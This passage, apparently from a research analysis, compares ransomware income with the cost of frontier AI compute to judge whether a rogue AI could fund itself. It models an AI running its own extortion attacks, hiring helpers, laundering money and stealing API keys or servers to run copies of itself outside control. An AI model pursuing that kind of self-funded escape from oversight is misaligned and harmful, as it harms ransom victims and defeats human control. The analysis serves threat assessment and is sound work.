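Most criminals lose nothing, but those whom police catch may lose everything, so few lose the average amount. A member of Ryuk who had extorted about $1.2 million must repay $1,219,106 (Greig, 2026, *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*). Volkov agreed to pay his victims at least $9.2 million (US Department of Justice, *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*), about 36 times what he received from the two ransoms.

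### What is left

An AI that carried out the attack itself would keep the affiliate's $800,000 and have no employees to pay. An AI agent already did much of this work in the JadePuffer attack. If an AI instead ran a ransomware brand and recruited human affiliates, as LockBit's administrator did, it would receive only a fifth of each ransom.

An AI working alone would still have to pay for servers, tools and money launderers, and for access wherever it could not break in by itself. It could also lose money to seizures. It might have to hire people for jobs that require a legal identity or physical work. Conti's payroll suggests that such people can be cheap to hire, so the table includes $50,000 for servers, tools and hired help together.

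| From a ransom of $1 million | Operator with affiliates | AI doing its own attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate's share | $800,000 | none |
| Access to the victim | the affiliate pays | $20,000 |
| Staff, servers and hired help | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Laundering, 10% of the remainder | $10,000 | $93,000 |
| Expected seizures, 5% of the remainder | $4,500 | $42,000 |
| **Left for compute** | **about $86,000** | **about $795,000** |

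The operator could therefore spend about 9% of the ransom on compute, and the AI could spend about 80%. With the least favourable figures, staff costs use up the operator's entire share, while the most favourable leave it with about 16% of the ransom.

The AI could spend about 47% to 92% of a ransom on computing. The low estimate assumes a broker who takes a fifth of the ransom, $150,000 for servers and helpers, a 20% laundering fee and a 10% loss to seizures. The high estimate assumes cheap access, $10,000 for servers, no helpers, a 5% laundering fee and a 2% loss to seizures. The affiliate's share matters more than all the other deductions together, so the result depends mainly on whether the AI can replace the affiliate.

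A human gang that used AI in place of affiliates could spend about 75% of a ransom on computing, just short of the AI's figure, if its leaders took no profit. But people go into ransomware to get rich, so the leaders would keep some of the money and have less to spend on chips. The US Department of Justice says that police seized $10 million in assets, including a food truck and a luxury fishing boat, from one of the three American ALPHV affiliates.

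The AI's 80% isn't all available for growth either, since some of it has to pay for the computing the AI uses to attack, negotiate and look for new victims. But from $100 million a year in ransoms, the central estimate for a top group, an AI would have about $80 million for compute, compared with about $9 million for a conventional operator.

### Why large purchases are harder

A cloud company will rent a single server to almost anyone with a valid means of payment, but new accounts usually have limits, and customers who want more have to answer more questions. Before renting out hundreds or thousands of chips, the company wants to know who the customer is and whether they can pay, and neither a gang nor an AI system has audited accounts or a credit history to show.

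Big customers generally sign contracts for months or years to get a lower price and a guaranteed supply. Such contracts suit a ransomware business badly because its income is irregular, leading groups last a median of only about two years, and it can't go to court if the provider closes the account and keeps the deposit. A long contract also gives investigators a fixed place to look.

Owning the chips would remove the need for a cloud provider, but the installation would still be large. A thousand H100s draw about a megawatt, as much as several hundred homes, and need a building with suitable power and cooling. People would have to sign the lease and install the machines, and any of them could talk to the police or steal the equipment.

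The market in 2026 also favours sellers. According to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available capacity for memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities. When established customers are waiting for hardware, a supplier has little reason to risk selling to an unknown one.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To comply, a data centre has to know who its large customers are, which makes it harder for any large buyer, including a ransomware group, to stay anonymous.

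Some marketplaces take cryptocurrency and ask for less information, but they are small. One advertises hundreds of H100s. If it had 300 and each rented for $3 an hour, renting them all for a year would cost about $7.9 million. That is most of the conventional operator's $9 million, but only about a tenth of the AI's $80 million.

Ransomware groups could also get computing from hosting companies that knowingly serve criminals, but police pursue those companies too. The US Department of Justice has indicted Media Land and ML.Cloud, two Russian companies already under US sanctions, along with three people, on charges of running infrastructure used in cyberattacks. A company with thousands of scarce AI chips would have much more to lose from such an indictment than one renting out ordinary servers.

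The share of ransom income that can be spent on computing falls as the sums grow. An AI with $1 million a year could probably spend nearly all of it. With $80 million, it would probably have to pay above the market price, depend on human partners who could betray it, or leave some of the money unspent.

### Stealing compute instead

All this assumes that a rogue actor pays for its compute. If it stole the compute instead, it would not have to launder money, pass credit checks or sign a contract. Thieves have already stolen valuable amounts of compute.

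The best-documented case happened at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. In March 2026 a researcher there was running AI agents on a server that was supposed to require a login. A software flaw switched the login off without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets a program use a company's AI models and charges the use to an account. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models (METR, 2026).

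An AI would need to collect a ransom of about $750,000 to have that much to spend on compute. The identity-security company Okta describes a larger theft that cost an organisation nearly $1 million, and a smaller one that left a software architect with a $25,000 bill.

Supporting a large operation through theft would take many thefts. The METR attacker used about $200,000 of credits a week, or $10 million a year at the same rate. Sustaining that for a year would take 17 such thefts, each starting as the last one ended. Matching the AI's $80 million would take about eight thefts under way at any time, and more than 130 in a year. Qilin had 353 claimed attacks in a single quarter, so the number alone doesn't rule it out.

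Few victims would be as easy to steal from unnoticed as METR was. Its staff were accustomed to heavy use of AI models and to large numbers of error messages, so the extra traffic did not stand out. The developer had provided the credits for free, so METR had no bill to check, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Most customers would notice a bill of $200,000 a week. If a typical theft yielded $25,000, as in the architect's case, reaching $80 million would take 3,200 thefts a year.

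Okta notes that some AI companies also detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. Because a handful of companies supply most of the leading models, a thief who depended on stolen keys could lose many of them at once when one company improved its detection.

A stolen API key also provides only part of what a rogue AI would need. It lets the thief use a model that runs on the developer's machines, under the developer's control. That may be enough for a criminal gang, but an AI system trying to survive outside anyone's control needs machines where it can run a copy of itself, so it would have to break into servers or cloud accounts with suitable chips. Training a frontier model on stolen chips would be harder still, because the owner of that many linked chips would probably notice the loss within weeks.

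Stolen computing is therefore most useful to a small actor. It could run a few copies of a model, or keep them running through a month without a ransom. An actor that wanted a large and steady supply of computing would still have to buy most of it.

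## What it costs to train and run frontier AI

AI companies have four large computing costs. A *final training run* produces the released model. *Research computing* covers that run and everything leading up to it, such as experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. *Inference* is the cost of running finished models for users. *Building data centres* means paying up front for chips, buildings and power connections, which a different company often does.

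The four overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that publish or leak the most about their spending, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, which use the rent to recover what they spent on data centres.

### One training run at three prices

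OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The hardware that trained it cost about $800 million to buy, but the amortised cost of the training run was about $40 million. Both estimates come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough study of training costs at the time.

The lower figure charges the run only for the value the hardware lost while the run was using it, plus electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, which gives this formula for the hardware:

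*amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32*

A three-month run on $100 million of new hardware would cost about $8 million plus electricity, leaving the owner with hardware worth about $92 million. The gap between the hardware's purchase price and the cost of the run is widest for short runs and for chips that were already old when the run began.

The study also estimates the cost of a run by multiplying the chip-hours used by the hourly price of renting a chip. This method is simpler and needs fewer assumptions, but its estimates were about twice as high on average, because developers usually own their chips or have private deals that are cheaper than public cloud prices. If that ratio held for GPT-4, renting the chips at public prices would have cost about $80 million.

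Training GPT-4 costs $40 million, $80 million or $800 million, depending on how the developer gets the chips. The $40 million figure applies to a company that already owns the chips and has other work for them before and after the training run. Someone starting with nothing would need $800 million to buy them. They could recover much of that by selling the chips afterwards, but they would need the full amount up front. The $80 million figure applies to someone who can persuade a cloud company to rent them thousands of linked chips for months.

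None of these figures includes staff. For GPT-4 and three other models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the whole cost of development, with experiments and researchers' pay. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it, counting shares in the company as pay, and computing hardware for 47% to 64%. Energy was only 2% to 6%. Getting enough power to one place is harder than paying for it. Google's Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, according to the summary that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) published as *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*

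### Final runs since GPT-4

The 2024 study counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten that had used the most computation when it came out. It found that the amortised cost of training such a model had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise faster and said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

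Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which means they double about every six and a half months. This is consistent with the group's estimates that training computation grows 5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold (5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4).

The most detailed estimate for a model newer than GPT-4 is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Its evidence includes satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million if every input were at its low end and $1.2 billion if every input were at its high end.

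Buying the chips would again have cost much more than renting them. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips and its hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that price, 63,000 chips would cost $2.2 billion, between five and six times the rental cost of the run.

When the size of the cluster is unknown, analysts estimate the cost of a training run from the number of calculations it took. They divide that number by the calculations a chip performs in an hour in practice, which is well below its theoretical maximum, and multiply the resulting chip-hours by the rental price. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took 10 to 50 trillion trillion calculations. If H100s ran at a quarter of their top speed and each rented for $2.12 an hour, the run would have cost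 between $24 million and $120 million.

| Model | Release | What the figure measures | Final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | Amortised hardware and energy | $30 million |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Rental | about $50 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Rental | about $390 million |

Costs do not rise with every new model. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Before that, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation than for the previous one. Epoch AI thought at the time that rapid growth could return, because OpenAI had far more compute than its training runs were using.

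Two rough methods put the cost of the largest final training run in late 2026 at about $6 billion and $2 billion. The first starts from GPT-4.5's $390 million and assumes that the cost grows 3.5-fold a year from the end of its training. The second starts from the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. It assumes that half goes to research, a tenth of the research spending goes to final runs, and the largest model takes four-fifths of the spending on final runs, as GPT-4.5 roughly did.

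A training run costing $2 billion to $6 billion is physically possible. At $2.60 per chip-hour, that would pay for 260,000 to 790,000 H100-equivalents for four months, and Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has 1.5 million. The lower end seems more likely to me only if developers have kept spending the way OpenAI did in 2024, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they have. Buying the chips would cost at least $11 billion if the ratio of purchase cost to training cost is the same as for GPT-4.5.

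### Why research costs ten times as much as the final run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6%.

The other 90% paid for working out what to train. Researchers test an idea on small models, then on larger ones, and drop it if the improvement disappears. They also use existing models to generate training data for new ones. Some of the money goes to basic research not tied to a product, and some to models the company decides not to release. A mistake in a final run can waste months of computing on tens of thousands of chips, so it makes sense to spend heavily beforehand to avoid one.

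Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as its final run, based largely on older models such as GPT-3. The OpenAI figures imply about ten times as much. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's research budget also covers work on future models and on ones that were never released. But a company has to pay for that work too if it wants to stay at the frontier.

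The $5 billion is uncertain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and that reporters later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Without that adjustment, total research computing would be $4 billion, and the final runs would still be only 12% of it.

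The percentages also measure money, not calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for results, than during final runs. Final runs therefore account for more than a tenth of the calculations, though probably not most of them.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, also spent less than a quarter of their research computing on final runs. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns from the leaders what works could repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost. A developer trying to take the lead has nobody to copy, so the relevant cost of advancing the frontier is the whole research budget.

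### Inference and the companies' total bills

OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, against revenue of about $3.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion, and another $4.1 billion on research computing. Both companies' revenue was well above the cost of serving customers, so inference at this scale pays for itself. To fund research, a company needs investors or profits from older models.

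OpenAI's inference figure excludes the computing that Microsoft pays for to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI estimates that including it would raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%. By 2025, OpenAI was splitting its own compute roughly evenly between research and inference.

Spending on compute has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

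| Compute spending | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no comparable figure | $433 million |
| 2024 | about $6 billion to $7 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | about $16 billion | about $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion planned | $18.8 billion in nine months |

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are the most reliable in the table because the company published them in its filing to go public. The research site Sacra gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense as $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months. Together with the quarterly ratios of revenue to compute, these figures imply about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, so the quarterly expense nearly tripled between the first quarter and the third.

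Compute also rose as a share of Anthropic's revenue, from 48% in the second quarter to 58% in the third (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Half of the third quarter's compute, worth $5 billion, came under short-term contracts. Anthropic stated in its filing that this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. A small, anonymous customer is unlikely to get a discount on short-term compute when one of the world's largest customers pays extra for it.

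The extra expense helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. The other main cause was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo says run over the next two decades. If Anthropic paid in equal instalments, it would owe about $45 billion a year, slightly more than it spends now.

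### Building a data centre, or renting one

Large data centres are usually described by the electric power they can draw, since power is often harder to get than land. A gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

To combine the two, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly one, much as a mortgage turns the price of a house into annual payments. For each dollar spent on servers and networking, the owner has to recover about 24 cents a year, including the cost of capital. For buildings it is 13 cents, because they last longer. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year. Working backwards from these numbers gives an approximate breakdown:

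| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | about $24 billion | about $5.8 billion |
| Building, cooling, substations and land | about $14 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| Electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and water | none | $0.9 billion |
| **Total** | **$38 billion** | **$8.5 billion** |

Servers make up 60% of the yearly cost. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total, at the average industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Free electricity would save the owner far less than a delay would cost, because the servers lose value even when idle.

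The yearly total rises to about $13 billion if the servers remain useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if they remain useful for seven. Actual sites differ from Epoch AI's model in location, taxes and equipment, and some generate their own power, which the model leaves out.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a somewhat higher typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for computing hardware and the same $14 billion for the rest. Both estimates are per gigawatt of server power. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling. This difference explains some of the conflicting figures in the press. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

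Renting a data center avoids the wait to build one. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for the terms, which are $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a right to cancel.

Anthropic's lease would come to $5.70 per chip-hour if it covered only Colossus 1. It also includes part of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. The lease costs more per year than Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025, and about twice what the original Colossus hardware cost to buy, though Colossus was smaller then.

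### The world's compute, and what an hour of it costs

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Assuming a delay of three to six months for installation, between 12 million and 16 million were in operation. Five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) were using about 6 million of these, and OpenAI probably had the most, with 1.74 million. Cloud customers, smaller AI companies and the systems that choose advertisements and videos used much of the rest.

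The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it grew 2.6-fold over the year to November 2026. If it grows at that rate throughout 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's processors, a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

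H100-equivalents leave out memory and networking, which have both improved a great deal in newer chips, so they understate how much more useful the stock of chips has become for AI agents. Measured by an index that includes both, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that total AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in May, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

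An hour on an H100 cost around $2 in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's $16 billion computing bill for 2025 is consistent with that price. OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, averaging about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. Dividing the bill by 900,000 chips and the number of hours in a year gives $2.03 per chip-hour.

Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, but demand in 2026 was so strong that prices rose by about 30% between January and May. That would put the price of an H100-hour at about $2.60. Judging by Anthropic's filing, short-term compute was still expensive in the third quarter, so $3 an hour is a reasonable estimate for a small customer in late 2026, with a range of $2 to $4. At $3, one H100-equivalent running all year costs about $26,000.

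### What the fall in AI shares could change

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks.

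The industry had come to depend on borrowing. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would begin to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Anthropic relies even more directly on debt taken on by others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified almost $50 billion of this debt, mostly arranged early in the year, before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly.

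About $34.5 billion was for chips. Investors lend the money to a company that exists only to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips. Broadcom, which profits from every chip delivered, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion, for data centres, is financed in much the same way, with Google as the guarantor.

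Lenders value the guarantee. They accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs but asked for 8.5% on the part it doesn't, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Still, lenders risked $4.5 billion on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips, which is why Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

On 26 October, before the worst of the fall in shares, Anthropic announced a larger arrangement of the same kind, a $63 billion chip lease with a Broadcom guarantee and deliveries starting in 2027. A guarantee is only as reliable as the company behind it, so if suppliers' finances weaken, lenders will want higher interest or will lend less. Because the same few companies are each other's customers, suppliers and guarantors, financial trouble at one could spread quickly to the others.

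Anthropic would not run out of money soon. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). This would cover its current compute bill for almost four years even with no revenue. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Projects that companies have planned but not yet financed are more exposed.

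The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if spending slowed sharply. Suppose the stock reaches 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after 32 million were added during the year. If spending then stayed flat, better chips would still raise additions to about 48 million in 2027, nearly doubling the stock. If spending fell by half, the stock would grow by about 45%. A slowdown would also take time to affect growth, because builders tend to finish data centres they have already started.

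Final training runs are even less tied to total spending. They take perhaps 5% of a leading developer's compute budget, so a company with a frozen budget could still pay for a run several times larger by cutting back on experiments or serving users. It might also decide that a larger run wasn't worth it, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. If training costs rose above or fell below the 3.5-fold trend for a year or two, that would therefore be weak evidence about the state of the financial markets.

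The trend probably has to slow eventually. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, and they can't keep doing that once they have most of the supply. After that, fourfold annual growth would require total capital expenditure to more than double each year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

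The price of a chip-hour could change sooner. At $3 an hour, Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in one quarter would be equivalent to about 760,000 H100-equivalents running all quarter. Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. If other customers are also cutting back when it does, cloud companies will have many chips to rent out and fewer established buyers. Prices would probably fall, and cloud companies might become less selective about whom they rent to.

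## How much computing power ransom income would buy

Converting a yearly income into chips takes one division:

*chips rented all year = yearly income ÷ (8,760 hours × price per chip-hour)*

Renting an H100 at $2.50 an hour costs $21,900 a year. The $820 million in ransoms that Chainalysis first counted for 2025 would pay for about 37,000 H100s for a year. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, so the entire ransomware trade could have rented roughly 0.2% of them. ALPHV, the highest earner in FinCEN's data with an average of $132 million a year, could have rented about 6,000.

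The $820 million would rent about 37,500 chips running day and night for a year, or about 450,000 for a month. The larger number would be more useful for training a model, but no cloud company is likely to rent that many to an anonymous customer.

### The price in late 2026

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for renting an H100 in mid-October. An index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. Established customers can negotiate, but a customer with no history will probably pay closer to the advertised price, so the $3 estimate for a small customer may be slightly too low for a criminal.

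| Price per chip-hour | Cost of one H100 for a year | Whole trade in 2025 ($820 million) | ALPHV's average ($132 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $17,500 | 46,800 chips | 7,500 chips |
| $2.50 | $21,900 | 37,400 | 6,000 |
| $2.74 | $24,000 | 34,200 | 5,500 |
| $3.00 | $26,300 | 31,200 | 5,000 |
| $3.53 | $30,900 | 26,500 | 4,300 |
| $4.00 | $35,000 | 23,400 | 3,800 |

Doubling the price halves the number of chips a group's income would buy. The uncertainty about price is no worse than the uncertainty about income, because the low and high estimates of a top group's income differ by a factor of four.

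The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks GPU rental prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s, which customers can rent without a contract, as sold out from February to April 2026. Contracts were still available, but those of three months or more typically required a quarter of the price in advance.

The same money would buy more computing power if it went to renting newer chips. SemiAnalysis put the price of a B200, a later Nvidia chip, at $3.68 an hour in April, when an H100 cost about $2.80. A B200 does more than twice as many calculations per second, so the computing power of one H100 cost about $1.64 an hour when rented as part of a B200. At the same price ratio, the $820 million that would rent 31,000 H100s at $3 an hour would rent B200s equal to about 54,000 H100s. But the newer chips are in high demand, and a customer who can't answer a provider's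 questions would have trouble getting them.

Computing is cheapest for companies that own their data centres. Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of a large site at $8.5 million per megawatt. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 900 per megawatt. At that density, the owner's cost is about $1.08 per H100-equivalent per hour. A ransomware group paying $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent would get about a third as much computing per dollar.

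The illegal market in chips can apparently handle purchases as large as a year's ransomware income. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, or over $1.5 billion a year, which is more than ransomware has earned in any year on record. But the buyers presumably had buildings, power and staff ready for the chips, and a gang would need those too.

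### The income against the cost of frontier AI

The next table uses the central estimates of $1 billion a year for the whole trade and $100 million for a top group, and a chip price of $3 an hour. An AI that carried out its own attacks could spend about 80% of its ransoms on compute, while an operator that relied on affiliates could spend about 9%. For the whole trade, the "after costs" column applies the 80% figure to every ransom. This assumes that AI systems have replaced all the affiliates and that nobody takes a profit, so the result is close to the maximum.

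| | Whole trade, before costs | Whole trade, after costs | Top group, before costs | Top group, AI doing its own attacks | Top group, operator with affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $1 billion | $800 million | $100 million | $80 million | $9 million |
| H100s rented all year | 38,000 | 30,000 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 340 |
| GPT-4.5's final training run ($390 million) | 2.6 runs | 2.1 runs | 26% | 21% | 2% |
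| Largest final run of late 2026 ($2 billion to $6 billion) | 17–50% | 13–40% | 1.7–5% | 1.3–4% | 0.15–0.45% |
| Anthropic's compute, late-2026 rate ($40 billion a year) | 2.5% | 2% | 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| One-gigawatt site, cost per year ($8.5 billion) | 12% | 9% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| One-gigawatt site, up front ($38 billion) | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.26% | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| World AI capital expenditure (about $1 trillion a year) | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.0009% |

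OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. The $820 million in ransom income from 2025 would cover six days of that spending. A top group's $100 million would cover about 17 hours, and the conventional operator's $9 million would cover about an hour and a half.

### Which comparisons are fair

The training-run rows make criminals look richest, and they need the most careful reading. GPT-4.5 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and $390 million is only the rent for its final run. A frontier developer spends about ten times as much on research computing as on final runs. At that ratio, the whole trade's gross income would pay for about a quarter of the computing behind a model like GPT-4.5, and an AI with a top group's income would pay for 2%. Similarly, the trade's $1 billion is 24% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in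 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Someone copying published methods could skip many of the experiments, so the cost of the final training run alone is the better measure for them. This applies only if they can rent tens of thousands of linked chips for months.

Comparing one year's income with the price of a data centre understates how much computing power the income would buy. The buildings last for many years and the servers for several, so a company doesn't expect to pay for them out of one year's income. For a one-gigawatt site, $1 billion covers 12% of the yearly cost but 2.6% of the up-front price. The 12% figure is right for a business that can borrow, while 2.6% is closer for a gang in its first year.

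A legitimate company could start with more computing power than a gang with the same annual budget because it can borrow. With $1 billion a year to spend, the company could finance about 118 megawatts, at an up-front cost of roughly $4.5 billion, and repay its lenders over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI notes that the largest developers plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. No bank will lend against future ransoms, so a gang would have to pay cash. It could add about 26 megawatts a year and would need four or five years to build what the company could start with, but half of the leading groups have not lasted much more than two years.

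A top ransomware group earns 0.25% of what Anthropic spends on compute, and the whole ransomware trade earns 0.1% of what the AI industry spends. Comparing the whole trade with Anthropic alone gives 2.5%, which is at least ten times either figure. That percentage is accurate but misleading, because no single group receives all the income. Dozens of rival groups divide it, and most of it goes to affiliates who work for several of them.

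Gross income against a compute bill is also lopsided, because a company pays its compute bill after earning the money legally, and a gang has to pay commissions and launderers first. The after-costs columns fix this. They don't fix the difference in what a dollar buys. OpenAI seems to have paid about $2 per chip-hour in 2025, so a gang paying $3 gets a third less computing than the dollar figures suggest. (Anthropic's short-term contracts are expensive too, which narrows the gap in that case.)

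World capital expenditure is a fair comparison for the ransomware trade's total income, since both are yearly sums, but not all of the trillion dollars buys chips. Axios notes that some of the big cloud companies' spending goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity, and on maintaining existing systems. Much of the computing they do buy runs advertising and video recommendations. If only half of the trillion bought working AI chips, ransomware income would still equal 0.2% of that spending.

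Comparing ransomware income with AI companies' revenue avoids most of these problems. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to Epoch AI. Ransomware's $820 million is 0.8% of that. The companies also spend investors' money, which this comparison leaves out, so it overstates ransomware groups' spending power relative to theirs.

### How the position reversed after 2023

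In 2023, ransomware victims paid about $1.2 billion by Chainalysis's later estimate, nearly three times the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute that year.

| Year | Ransomware income | Anthropic's compute spending | Income as a multiple of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1.2 billion | $433 million | 2.8 |
| 2024 | $892 million | about $2.5 billion | 0.36 |
| 2025 | $820 million | about $6.8 billion | 0.12 |
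| Late 2026 | $820 million (2025 income) | about $40 billion a year | 0.02 |

Anthropic's spending probably overtook ransomware income around the turn of 2024. Between 2023 and late 2026 the ratio of ransomware income to that spending fell by a factor of more than a hundred, almost entirely because Anthropic's spending grew about ninetyfold. Ransomware income dropped by about a third from its record year. If gangs were still earning $1.2 billion, the last figure in the table would be 0.03.

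The last row compares ransomware income in 2025 with a rate of spending in 2026. The difference in years should matter little, because the evidence for 2026 points to a total only slightly higher than in 2025. Even at the high estimate of $2 billion, total ransomware income would equal 5% of what Anthropic now spends.

Anthropic is an extreme case because it started small and grew faster than its rivals. The combined revenue of the two leading companies shows the same reversal on a smaller scale. Epoch AI puts it at an annual rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, and ransomware income over the preceding year was more than half that. Someone writing about self-funding AI at the time could reasonably have thought a large criminal income was comparable to a frontier company's, but that is now far from true.

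In 2023, ransomware income was 2.8 times Anthropic's compute spending. Victims would have to pay about $110 billion a year for it to return to that multiple.

### How fast a flat income loses ground

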